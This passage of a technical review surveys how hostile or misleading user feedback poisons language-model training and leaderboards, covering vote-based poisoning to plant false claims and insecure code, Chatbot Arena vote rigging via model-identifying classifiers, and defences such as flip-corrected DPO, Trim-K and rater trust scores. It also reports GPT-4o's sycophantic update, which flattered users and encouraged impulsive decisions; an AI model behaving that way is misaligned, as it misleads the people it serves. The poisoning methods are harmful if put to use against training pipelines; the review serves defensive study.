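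Most of the filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. The simulated honest users sent only ordinary messages, so the model had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse to learn from. The per-message filter found only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of what it removed was legitimate. It probably discarded some of the honest users' correctly labelled unsafe messages, which were already scarce.

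The per-user filter's result is harder to explain, because the error rate still rose to 38% even though the filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' data and no other data. Each run used only 200 training messages, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general pattern.

Real users can have the same effect as gaslight trolls without lying about anything. If a developer treats every unflagged message as acceptable, a user who sends abuse and never flags it causes that abuse to be labelled acceptable.

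Per-user filters also need several labels from each account. If an attacker casts one vote from each of 100 accounts, no account has enough history for the filter to assess. Attackers can keep the share of suspicious labels low by lying about only one topic, as in the disguised attacks on Dawid-Skene.

### How BlenderBot 3's users behaved

Ju and colleagues tested a severe case in which half of all users were trolls who usually lied. The BlenderBot 3 data better reflects behaviour on a public website. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022 and called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. They estimated that about 30% of participants either had adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages.

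Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample of the chatbot's messages. The table shows the percentage of messages that at least two of the three judged to be good. It doesn't show that 30% of users voted dishonestly.

| User's feedback on the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
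| Flagged as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

In adversarial conversations, the messages users liked were slightly better than the ones they didn't rate, and the messages they flagged were much worse, which suggests that these users mostly voted honestly. They also voted less often, liking 1.5% of the chatbot's messages compared with 2.6% in standard conversations. Being rude to a chatbot therefore seems to be a weak sign that someone will rate its answers falsely. A developer who discarded all feedback from rude users would lose many useful votes.

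But a small group of dishonest voters might not show up in the averages. The crowdworkers' judgement isn't a perfect standard either, because the user who started a conversation may know better than a stranger whether a reply was off topic.

Individual flags were unreliable even in standard conversations. Crowdworkers approved of 44% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, compared with about 85% of unrated messages. A flag is therefore useful evidence, but a developer who treated every flag as correct would often train the model to avoid good replies.

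Meta planned to train BlenderBot 3 on new data in large batches rather than let it learn immediately from each conversation (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). This gives developers time to look for attacks before the data affects the model.

Ju and colleagues tested their approach on 527 messages that real users sent to BlenderBot 3. A filter that considered each user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than one that judged each message separately. This supports using a person's record, but the test involved rude or unhelpful messages and didn't measure whether the filter could find false votes.

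Xu and colleagues trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the deployment data. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Real users' data can evidently improve a chatbot even when many of the users are hostile. However, the training also used the crowdworkers' judgements, so this comparison doesn't show how much the users' votes contributed.

### Voting for false claims

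*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a committed attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim but can only write prompts and vote.

Such a user can't write the model's answers, but can write prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, then vote for the false answer when it appears. The outcome has to be uncertain because voting changes little if the model always gives the same answer. Two 7-billion-parameter models produced the false statement in 47% and 68% of trials, so getting a false answer to vote for was not the main difficulty.

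Hillel and colleagues trained one of these models, Zephyr, with KTO, which learns from single votes. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% when the attacker's prompts were closer to the test question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

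A model that picked between the two options at random would choose the false one 50% of the time. At 51%, the attack had removed the model's preference for the correct answer but given it little preference for the false one. Even at 65%, the model did not reliably choose the false answer.

The attack was much weaker when Hillel and colleagues asked about the animal without offering two options. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false claim. By contrast, an attacker who could insert their own answers directly into the training data needed only 200 examples to get the claim into 93% of open-ended answers. Preventing users from writing the answers therefore provides real protection, at least against invented facts.

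It provided less protection against insecure code. After an attack with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended coding answers contained a security flaw that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behaviour the model already has is easier than teaching it a new one. Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar pattern with brand mentions, which reinforcement learning amplified once the model produced them often enough.

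The effects also depended on the training method and were much smaller with DPO than with KTO. After DPO training, the model chose the false claim about the animal in about 11% of two-option questions and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods' effects comparable.

In another test, the attacker promoted false financial news. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

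### Could this work on a commercial chatbot?

An attacker could cast 200 false votes in a few days, so the experiments deserve attention from companies that train on users' votes. But they don't show that 200 votes could change a commercial chatbot, because Hillel and colleagues constructed the voting records themselves and used a public preference dataset in place of honest users. They also trained two small models directly on these data, without filtering out suspicious accounts or prompts.

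A popular service also collects far more feedback. BlenderBot 3's users left more than 155,000 ratings, so 200 false ratings would have been only 0.13% of the total. The lowest share in Hillel and colleagues' test with financial news was about 1%. If the number of false votes matters rather than their share, having more feedback might not protect a company. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a commercial service.

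The effect of manipulated votes also depends on how a company uses them. With RLHF, much of the effect may disappear during policy training, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Hillel and colleagues didn't test RLHF. A company may also combine votes with other measures of quality, which would further reduce the votes' influence.

Votes can change more than a model's tone, so capping each account's votes is sensible even if users can't edit the answers. Another possible defence is to ignore votes on answers that mainly repeat text from the user's own prompt. This would target the attack's main weakness, which is that the attacker has to get the false claim into the prompt somehow. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences.

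### When honest votes mislead

Votes can also damage a model even when every voter is sincere. Suppose a user has month-old boiled eggs and hopes they are safe to eat. A chatbot that says they are fine may get a thumbs-up, while one that advises throwing them away gets no vote. The thumbs-up accurately reflects how the user felt, but it is poor evidence of whether the eggs are safe.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

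OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

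The votes may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that tested these changes separately, so the size of the votes' effect is unknown.

The filters designed for trolls would not have helped. They flag users who contradict a model's predictions or other people's answers, and a widespread liking for flattery causes neither kind of contradiction. If most votes reward the model for agreeing with users, such a filter might even remove the few users who objected.

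OpenAI's own tests failed for a related reason. Before the release, it gave the new model to a small number of users, and their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. But a test that relies on users' immediate reactions can't show that those reactions are misleading. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

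OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time. Bursztein's fixed test set could have caught the problem only if it already included examples of sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and would block future releases over behavioural problems even if users' votes were positive.

A company that ignored its users to avoid these problems would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied written complaints, which are more detailed than votes. They had two AI models revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%, respectively.

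These figures come from an AI judge whose verdicts on the real complaints agreed only weakly with a human check. In the same study, when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Replacing users with an AI judge would therefore remove some dishonest feedback, but it could also hide faults that only users notice.

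Even a sincere complaint may not apply to other users. An automated classifier labelled only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should affect the answers given to all users. The others included personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. A thumbs-down from a user who wanted a vegan recipe would look the same as one from a user who had spotted a dangerous mistake.

### Rigging a leaderboard

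Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, to make it harder for users to favour a particular company.

This anonymity is weak. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers. With suitable prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most of the models tested. A model's developer can identify it even more easily, by recording everything the model writes and looking for a match.

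Huang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who waits for a chosen model to appear and always votes for it, or always against it. They added these votes to about 1.7 million historical ones. Moving one of the top five models up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The paper's text gives the number as under 1,000, but that was true in only six of the eight cases. Models near the bottom had fewer honest votes and were easier to move. Raising the 129th model by four places took 381 votes, whereas raising the fifth model to first took 3,127.

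The attacker must submit far more prompts than votes, because the chosen model rarely appears. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 prompts, about 66 for each useful vote. Any limit on prompts therefore affects this attacker much more than one on votes.

Huang and colleagues estimate the attack's cost as the sum of building the classifier, obtaining enough accounts, and submitting the prompts. If the site had no defences, almost the whole cost would be the $440 needed to build the classifier. If it ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt separately, at about $2.20 each. Raising the fifth-ranked model by one place took 18,000 prompts, which would then cost about $40,000. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, the attacker would also need 180 accounts.

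But a better classifier could avoid much of that difficulty. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one that also recognised models from their answers to new prompts. It identified the right model for 161 of 180 real Chatbot Arena answers to prompts it hadn't seen. A rule against repeated prompts would do little to stop an attacker with such a classifier.

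### Every vote affects the ranking

Min and colleagues also found a more efficient way to use the votes. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all its votes together, so a vote between two models can affect the position of a third. Suppose the attacker's model is just below a rival. A vote against the rival in a comparison with some other model lowers the rival's score, so the attacker's model may overtake the rival without being in that comparison.

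The site had over 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared had few chances to vote. In a simulation with 20,000 false votes, this attacker raised the model by about four places on average, while one who voted in every comparison raised it by about ten. Voting in every comparison raised the model by five or six places even when it never appeared.

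These conditions favoured the simulated attacker, who knew every model's name. Min and colleagues also tried a more realistic version with 25 models and classifiers that sometimes made mistakes. The strategy raised the chosen models by an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history, and three with only the public scores. Most of the large gains were for models in the middle or lower part of the ranking, so they don't show that first place would be equally easy to reach.

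### Defending the leaderboard

When Huang and colleagues began working with Chatbot Arena's developers, the site already used a commercial service to block bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) when the paper appeared. The developers said then that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking, although a well-disguised attempt would be difficult to notice.

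One way to find malicious users is to check how unlikely their votes would be if they were honest. This caught simulated attackers who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include their chosen model. It failed when they followed the public ranking in those comparisons, because honest users tend to prefer the higher-ranked model too.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly false leaderboard scores to detect attackers. An attacker who votes according to these scores will vote differently from honest people, who judge the answers themselves. Adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to detect but made the public ranking less accurate.

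Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own attacks:

- Suspending users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the chosen model was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- The test for unlikely voting patterns caught one version of their more efficient strategy. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The version that used only the public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.
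- Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record reduced the gain from about nine or ten places to six or seven, even at the strictest setting.

The third defence also harms honest voting. If model A normally beats model B in 75% of comparisons, a filter that discards unlikely results may remove the other 25%. Model A would then seem to win every time, and an improved version of model B would have trouble rising in the rankings.

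No single defence stopped the attacks, but logins, prompt limits and CAPTCHAs can make them expensive. Even a reliable detector wouldn't identify who had organised the votes. Bursztein warns that attackers sometimes add fake support to innocent people's content to get them punished. If a leaderboard automatically removed any model with suspicious votes, a developer could easily get a rival's model removed by casting such votes for it.

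### Leaderboard votes as training data

A false vote on a leaderboard doesn't change any model by itself, but it could if a developer used the votes as preference pairs for training. Chatbot Arena has published a large archive of past votes. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Min and colleagues examined whether developers train on these votes, or how training on rigged ones would affect a model.

The direct effect would probably be small. The 3,127 votes that moved the fifth-ranked model to first place would be about 0.2% of the 1.7 million in the simulation. They would favour one model's answers on many subjects, so honest votes on the same subjects would partly counteract them. An attacker who wanted to spread a particular false claim would do better to target that claim than a model's rank.

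Rigged votes could still influence development indirectly. Huang and colleagues say that all major developers value rankings based on human votes. If a developer releases whichever of two model versions ranks higher on a leaderboard, the votes determine that choice even if they never enter a training dataset.

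## Learning from raters of unknown reliability

When false feedback gets past screening and a preference pair has only one label, the developer can still change how training uses that label. Some methods treat every label as possibly wrong and correct for this on average, while others estimate how much to trust each rater.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that a fixed share e of labels is reversed at random. They want a loss (the quantity that training minimises) whose average on noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

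Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss for the record "A over B", which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that choice. Suppose a rater truly prefers A. The dataset then contains "A over B" with probability 1 − e and "B over A" with probability e. Now score each record with a mixture, p × L(chosen, rejected) + q × L(rejected, chosen). Averaged over the possible flips, the mixture comes to

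[(1 − e)p + eq] × L(A, B) + [(1 − e)q + ep] × L(B, A)

This equals L(A, B) only if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving for p and q gives the corrected loss:

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)]/(1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, p is 1.33 and q is −0.33. If the model scores A one point above B, L(A, B) is 0.313 and L(B, A) is 1.313. The corrected loss is then −0.020 for a true record and 1.647 for a false one. With four true records for every false one, the corrected loss averages 0.313, the same as the loss with clean labels.

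In the earlier egg example, randomly reversing one record in five cut the one-week answer's share from 90% to 74%. The corrected loss makes the model fit a share of (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9, which is the original 90%.

The correction adds e/(1 − 2e), or 0.33, to the strength with which each record changes the model, without identifying which labels are false. With a score gap of 1, a true record's strength rises from 0.27 to 0.60 and a false one's from 0.73 to 1.06. Each false label therefore does more harm, but true labels outnumber false ones four to one. The combined effect of true and false labels averages 0.27 per record, as it would with clean labels, compared with 0.07 without the correction.

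Reacting more strongly to every label also makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model, the upper bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). Matching the guarantee for clean data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs. A sentiment classifier acted as the rater, and they reversed 40% of its choices at random. Reviews from ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, and those from the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The correction also works for reward models. With the same noise, reviews from RLHF scored 0.78 without the correction and 0.94 with it.

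A developer rarely knows the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, but some of the labels in that data may be flipped too.

### When an attacker chooses the flips

A single flip rate for the whole dataset can't describe an attack on one topic. In the earlier example, the attacker reversed 300 of the 500 records about egg storage, and those 300 made up only 0.3% of the dataset. If all 500 originally favoured the one-week answer, 40% still do. Setting e to 0.003, the flip rate across the dataset, leaves that share almost unchanged. Setting e to 0.2 lowers the share to 33%, because the correction strengthens the majority answer even when it is false.

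Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same weakness in simulations. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, they pushed the model in the wrong direction. The error in direction was 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.592 for the corrected version, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on the true labels. The correction restored some of the strength of the learned preferences but did not improve their direction.

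In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a defence designed for chosen flips. Like their earlier attack, it relies on each flip having a fixed effect in simplified DPO. The effect's size depends only on how much the two responses differ, so the defender can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false.

The Trim-K method removes the K pairs that could do the most damage if their labels were flipped, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to find the false labels.

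For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the training signal from its clean value. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the possible effects of the flips from largest to smallest, and N is the number of pairs, the limit is

[K × sₖ₊₁ + (s₁ + … + sₖ)]/N + K × sₖ₊₁/(N − K)

The first part of the limit covers the harm from discarding good data, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. However, the first part already includes (s₁ + … + sₖ)/N, the most that K flips can move the signal of undefended DPO. The limit is therefore never lower than the worst case without a defence. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter limit, but calculating it requires the clean labels. The proof bounds the possible damage, but it doesn't show that trimming reduces it.

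The experiments are better evidence of a benefit. Yang and colleagues trained simplified models on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning that the two behave identically. All three versions in the second row include an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

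| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the pairs with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steer the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trim-K removed 88% of the damage from the first attack, which flipped exactly the pairs that the defence discards. Against the targeted attack, it improved on the penalty alone by only 9%. In further tests on three datasets, the defences helped when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of the labels, but with fewer flips they could do more harm than the attack. A developer worried about one dishonest contractor would probably lose more than they gained by using these defences. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, but a K that is too high makes the defender throw away more good data.

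### Weighting each comparison

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a separate weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of P, RW-DPO replaces P with

wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)

At w = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5, the label has no effect, and at w = 0, the method reverses it. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label.

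A single label contains little evidence about whether someone flipped it. Luo and colleagues prove that if a developer knows the true scores and considers a flip as likely as not, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)). The error rate is 10% on the egg question, where the gap is 2.2, because one honest person in ten chooses the less popular answer. At a gap of 1, it is 27%.

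They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with flip correction | RW-DPO |
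|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the flip correction recovered less than half of the loss, even though it used the true flip rate. RW-DPO did much better, but probably not mainly by finding flips. It flagged only about 30% of them, at least half of its flags were false alarms, and it also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. PLC-DPO did just as well, although it spread its corrections evenly over true and false labels.

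RW-DPO checks labels against a model trained on those same labels. On the poisoned egg topic, that model would learn the false answer, and RW-DPO might then reverse the honest labels.

### Giving each rater a trust score

A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can look for patterns across that rater's answers. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, gives each rater a probability q of reporting the choice that the Bradley-Terry model describes:

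P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(gap) + (1 − q) × σ(−gap)

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. An honest rater has a q near 1, a guesser has 0.5, and a consistent liar has 0. If every rater has the same q, the model reduces to the random-flip model.

TriTrust-PBRL instead multiplies the gap by a trust score. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed it to train robots from comparisons of their behaviour. The probability that rater k prefers run i to run j is

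σ(aₖ × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where R is the reward model's score and aₖ is the rater's trust. Positive trust means that the rater tends to agree with the reward model, and zero means that their answers contain no information. If trust is negative, the method reverses the rater's answers.

Training learns the trust scores and the reward model together. Each step changes a rater's trust by

learning rate × (actual choice − predicted probability) × score gap

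where the actual choice is 1 if the rater prefers run i and 0 otherwise. Suppose run X scores two points more than run Y, every rater starts with a trust of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5 (much larger than in practice). The model predicts that each rater will choose X with probability σ(0.5 × 2), or 0.73.

- An honest rater chooses X. Trust changes by 0.5 × (1 − 0.73) × 2 = 0.27 and rises to 0.77.
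- A lying rater chooses Y. Trust changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.73) × 2 = −0.73 and falls to −0.23.
- A random rater chooses X half the time. The average change is −0.23, which leaves trust at 0.27.

If the liar chooses Y again, the reward model now treats that answer as weak evidence for X. Further steps move the random rater's trust score towards zero on average. The real algorithm also rescales the scores so that the most trusted or distrusted rater scores 1 or −1, and it reduces the influence of raters with scores near zero more sharply than the formula alone would.

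### Robot tests and the reliable majority

Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust-PBRL on simulated robots with simulated raters. No two raters judged the same pair, so majority voting was impossible. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, which gives all raters equal weight, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to handle individual bad labels.

With three honest raters and one who consistently lied, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time on a sweeping task. RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. Its lead was smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of lying, because random answers harm the other methods less.

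A consistent liar can be more useful than a guesser. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two honest raters, two guessers and a liar produced a score of 533. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the liar with a third guesser, the score fell to 263. By 3,000 comparisons the difference had disappeared.

These results depend on a reliable majority. Reversing both the reward model's scores and the trust assigned to every rater leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. Dawid-Skene has the same ambiguity between honest and lying workers. A robot trained on the wrong one of these two solutions would learn to do the opposite of the task.

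TriTrust-PBRL settles this by starting with all score gaps at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the first update is roughly a vote count. In a separate test without robots, Hosseini and colleagues ran each mix of raters 200 times. The method learned the right direction in every run with three honest raters and one liar, and in none with one honest rater and three liars. They then tried every possible mix of ten raters. The method was right about 99% of the time when honest raters outnumbered liars, and little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

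The reward model's starting point matters even when most raters are honest. With three honest raters and one liar, a model that began with large random scores learned the right direction in only 36% of runs, because the first trust scores depended on which raters happened to agree with the random scores.

### Tests on real raters

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (*Finding the Signal in the Spam*, 2026) use the same formula as TriTrust-PBRL but give each item a fixed score instead of training a reward model. They point out that Crowd-BT needs gold questions to set its initial estimates of the workers, while their algorithm, BoRaEM, does not.

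BoRaEM was tested on two sets of answers from real crowdworkers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements about which of two people looked older. BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that trusted everyone equally. In the other, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages. BoRaEM scored 69.6%, Bradley-Terry 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

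The gain on the first dataset may have been small because its creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions. Shejole and colleagues also tested the methods with simulated workers who guessed, lied or always chose one side, making up as much as 44% of the workforce. Bradley-Terry's performance fell sharply, while BoRaEM remained among the best. Similarly, Dawid-Skene helped much more against simulated liars than on most real datasets.

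BoRaEM doesn't transfer directly to chatbots because it can learn an item's score only if the item appears in several comparisons, and a chatbot's answer may appear in only one. A reward model like the one in TriTrust-PBRL avoids this problem because it can score answers it wasn't trained on.

Few language-model datasets contain several opinions about the same pair of responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses two that do. Its method, RGPO, applies Dawid-Skene to estimate each rater's reliability and the most likely preference for each pair (A, B or a tie). It then discards the ties and trains with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.51.

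One dataset, MultiPref, had 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. On a benchmark of difficult questions, RGPO raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered that of a Qwen model from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that did very badly on the second dataset. On that dataset, RGPO raised the Llama model's win rate on another benchmark from 12% to 26%.

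The second dataset didn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed answers as one rater's, all the second-listed answers as another's, and so on. The reliability scores therefore don't describe actual people. The improvement on that dataset may come mostly from discarding and down-weighting disputed pairs.

### Users who compare two answers

Chatbot users occasionally see two answers and choose one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the answers from two models of different strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one should choose it about half the time. The probability that a user chooses the stronger model is

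½ + η × (μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is the stronger model's average win rate among attentive people. Cai and Li estimate that a few tens of expert judgements are enough to measure μ.

They simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices with DPO. When the two answers came from models with μ = 0.74, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 60% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users then choose each side equally often.

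Cai and Li's formula does not account for raters who lie. Someone who always votes for the weaker model looks careless, so the filter would probably remove them, but a user who votes dishonestly on only one topic would look attentive.

### What each method needs

| Method | Rater identities | Several labels per comparison | Trusted data or other knowledge | Raters or flips in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
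| Flip-corrected DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | No | No | The flip rate | Simulated |
| Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | An upper limit on flips | Simulated |
| RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) | No | No | A roughly correct first model | Simulated |
| Crowd-BT | Yes | No, but items must recur | Gold questions | Real, plus simulated spammers and liars |
| BoRaEM (Shejole and colleagues) | Yes | No, but items must recur | None | Real, plus simulated spammers and liars |
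| TriTrust-PBRL (Hosseini and colleagues) | Yes | No | A reliable majority | Simulated |
| Crowd-PrefRL | Yes | Yes | None | Simulated |
| RGPO (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, or a substitute | Yes | None | Real |
| Attentiveness filter (Cai and Li) | Yes, with a voting history | No | A few tens of expert labels | Simulated |

*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a robot-training method that combines all users' answers to each comparison before training the reward model. The method estimates users' reliability from the agreement between them, so each comparison needs several answers. The tests used simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people.

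A method with "None" in the fourth column may still need a reliable majority. Methods that learn reliability only from the raters' answers need some basis for favouring one side when raters disagree.

TriTrust-PBRL's requirements best fit a vendor with named contractors and one label per comparison, although nobody has published a test of it on a language model. A developer using an anonymous public dataset can choose among the first three methods, or try RGPO with substitute identities if each comparison has several labels. In the tests with real raters, nobody knew whether any rater had lied on purpose. All the known liars were simulated, and most followed one simple rule throughout.

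### Building up trust before lying

A trust score averages over all of a rater's answers, so an attacker can earn a high score on topics they don't care about. Suppose the two answers in every comparison differ in score by 2. An honest rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time and has a trust of 1. If that rater reverses 5% of their answers, their trust falls only to 0.84.

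An attacker can do even better by always choosing the higher-scoring answer except on the 5% they want to change. Their trust is then 1.47, higher than the honest rater's. TriTrust-PBRL reduces this advantage by compressing high trust scores so that none exceeds 1. A trusted liar therefore has little more influence than a trusted honest rater, whereas a similarly careful attacker could outvote three honest workers under Dawid-Skene. That influence is still enough for the attack to succeed if the attacker supplied most of the labels on a topic.

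Hosseini and colleagues tested raters who lied at random on a quarter or half of their comparisons. The method gave these raters trust scores near zero or slightly positive, so it largely ignored them. The test doesn't show how the method would treat a rater who lies on one topic and is honest on all others. A separate trust score for each topic would expose that pattern, but each topic would need enough labels from that rater and enough honest raters for comparison.

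### New accounts

An attacker who loses trust can open another account, so the developer has to decide how far to trust someone with no history. Trusting newcomers fully encourages attackers to keep replacing their accounts, but giving newcomers no trust means ignoring all the honest ones.

In Cai and Li's setting with μ = 0.74, suppose the developer keeps users who choose the stronger model in at least 32 of 50 comparisons. This removes about 4% of fully attentive users and keeps about 3% of those who guess. With five comparisons and a threshold of four, it removes 39% of attentive users and keeps 19% of guessers. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data, where the raters with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labelled very little.

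Extra accounts can also create a false majority. If six of ten accounts always lie and four are always honest, a method that trusts everyone equally learns the wrong answer but gives it only a 60% probability. TriTrust-PBRL would probably learn to distrust the four honest accounts and reverse their answers, so all ten would support the wrong answer. Signed trust therefore makes limits on account creation more important.

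### Honest minorities

Suppose 70% of raters consistently prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. A reward model that weights all raters equally learns a 70% preference for short answers, which accurately describes the group. TriTrust-PBRL would give the minority negative trust and count each of their votes for a detailed answer as a vote for a short one. The model would then learn an almost unanimous preference for short answers.

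Methods without trust scores can also erase a minority view. The flip correction turns a 70% majority into 83% if the assumed flip rate e is 0.2, and into 100% if e is 0.3. A developer could easily set e too high by treating all disagreement as error. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of about 16% if each pair of responses had one right answer and everyone erred independently.

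RGPO discards many disputed pairs, though it doesn't reverse anyone's answers. On MultiPref, it treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when Huang and colleagues gave every rater's answer equal weight. They describe the additional ties as ambiguous and noisy, but some may reflect real differences in taste. Their benchmarks measure a single overall win rate, so they can't distinguish those differences from noise.

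Asking raters the same question twice can expose random answers, but it wouldn't separate a stable minority from consistent liars, because both give the same answer each time. On factual questions, a developer can check a few answers to see who is right. Questions of taste have no right answer to check against. A developer who wants to record how opinion divides on them should at least rule out negative trust, which would count minority votes for the other side. The model might still give those votes no weight. Hosseini and colleagues note that Crowd-PrefRL can identify groups with minority views, which would let a developer examine a group before deciding whether to discount it.

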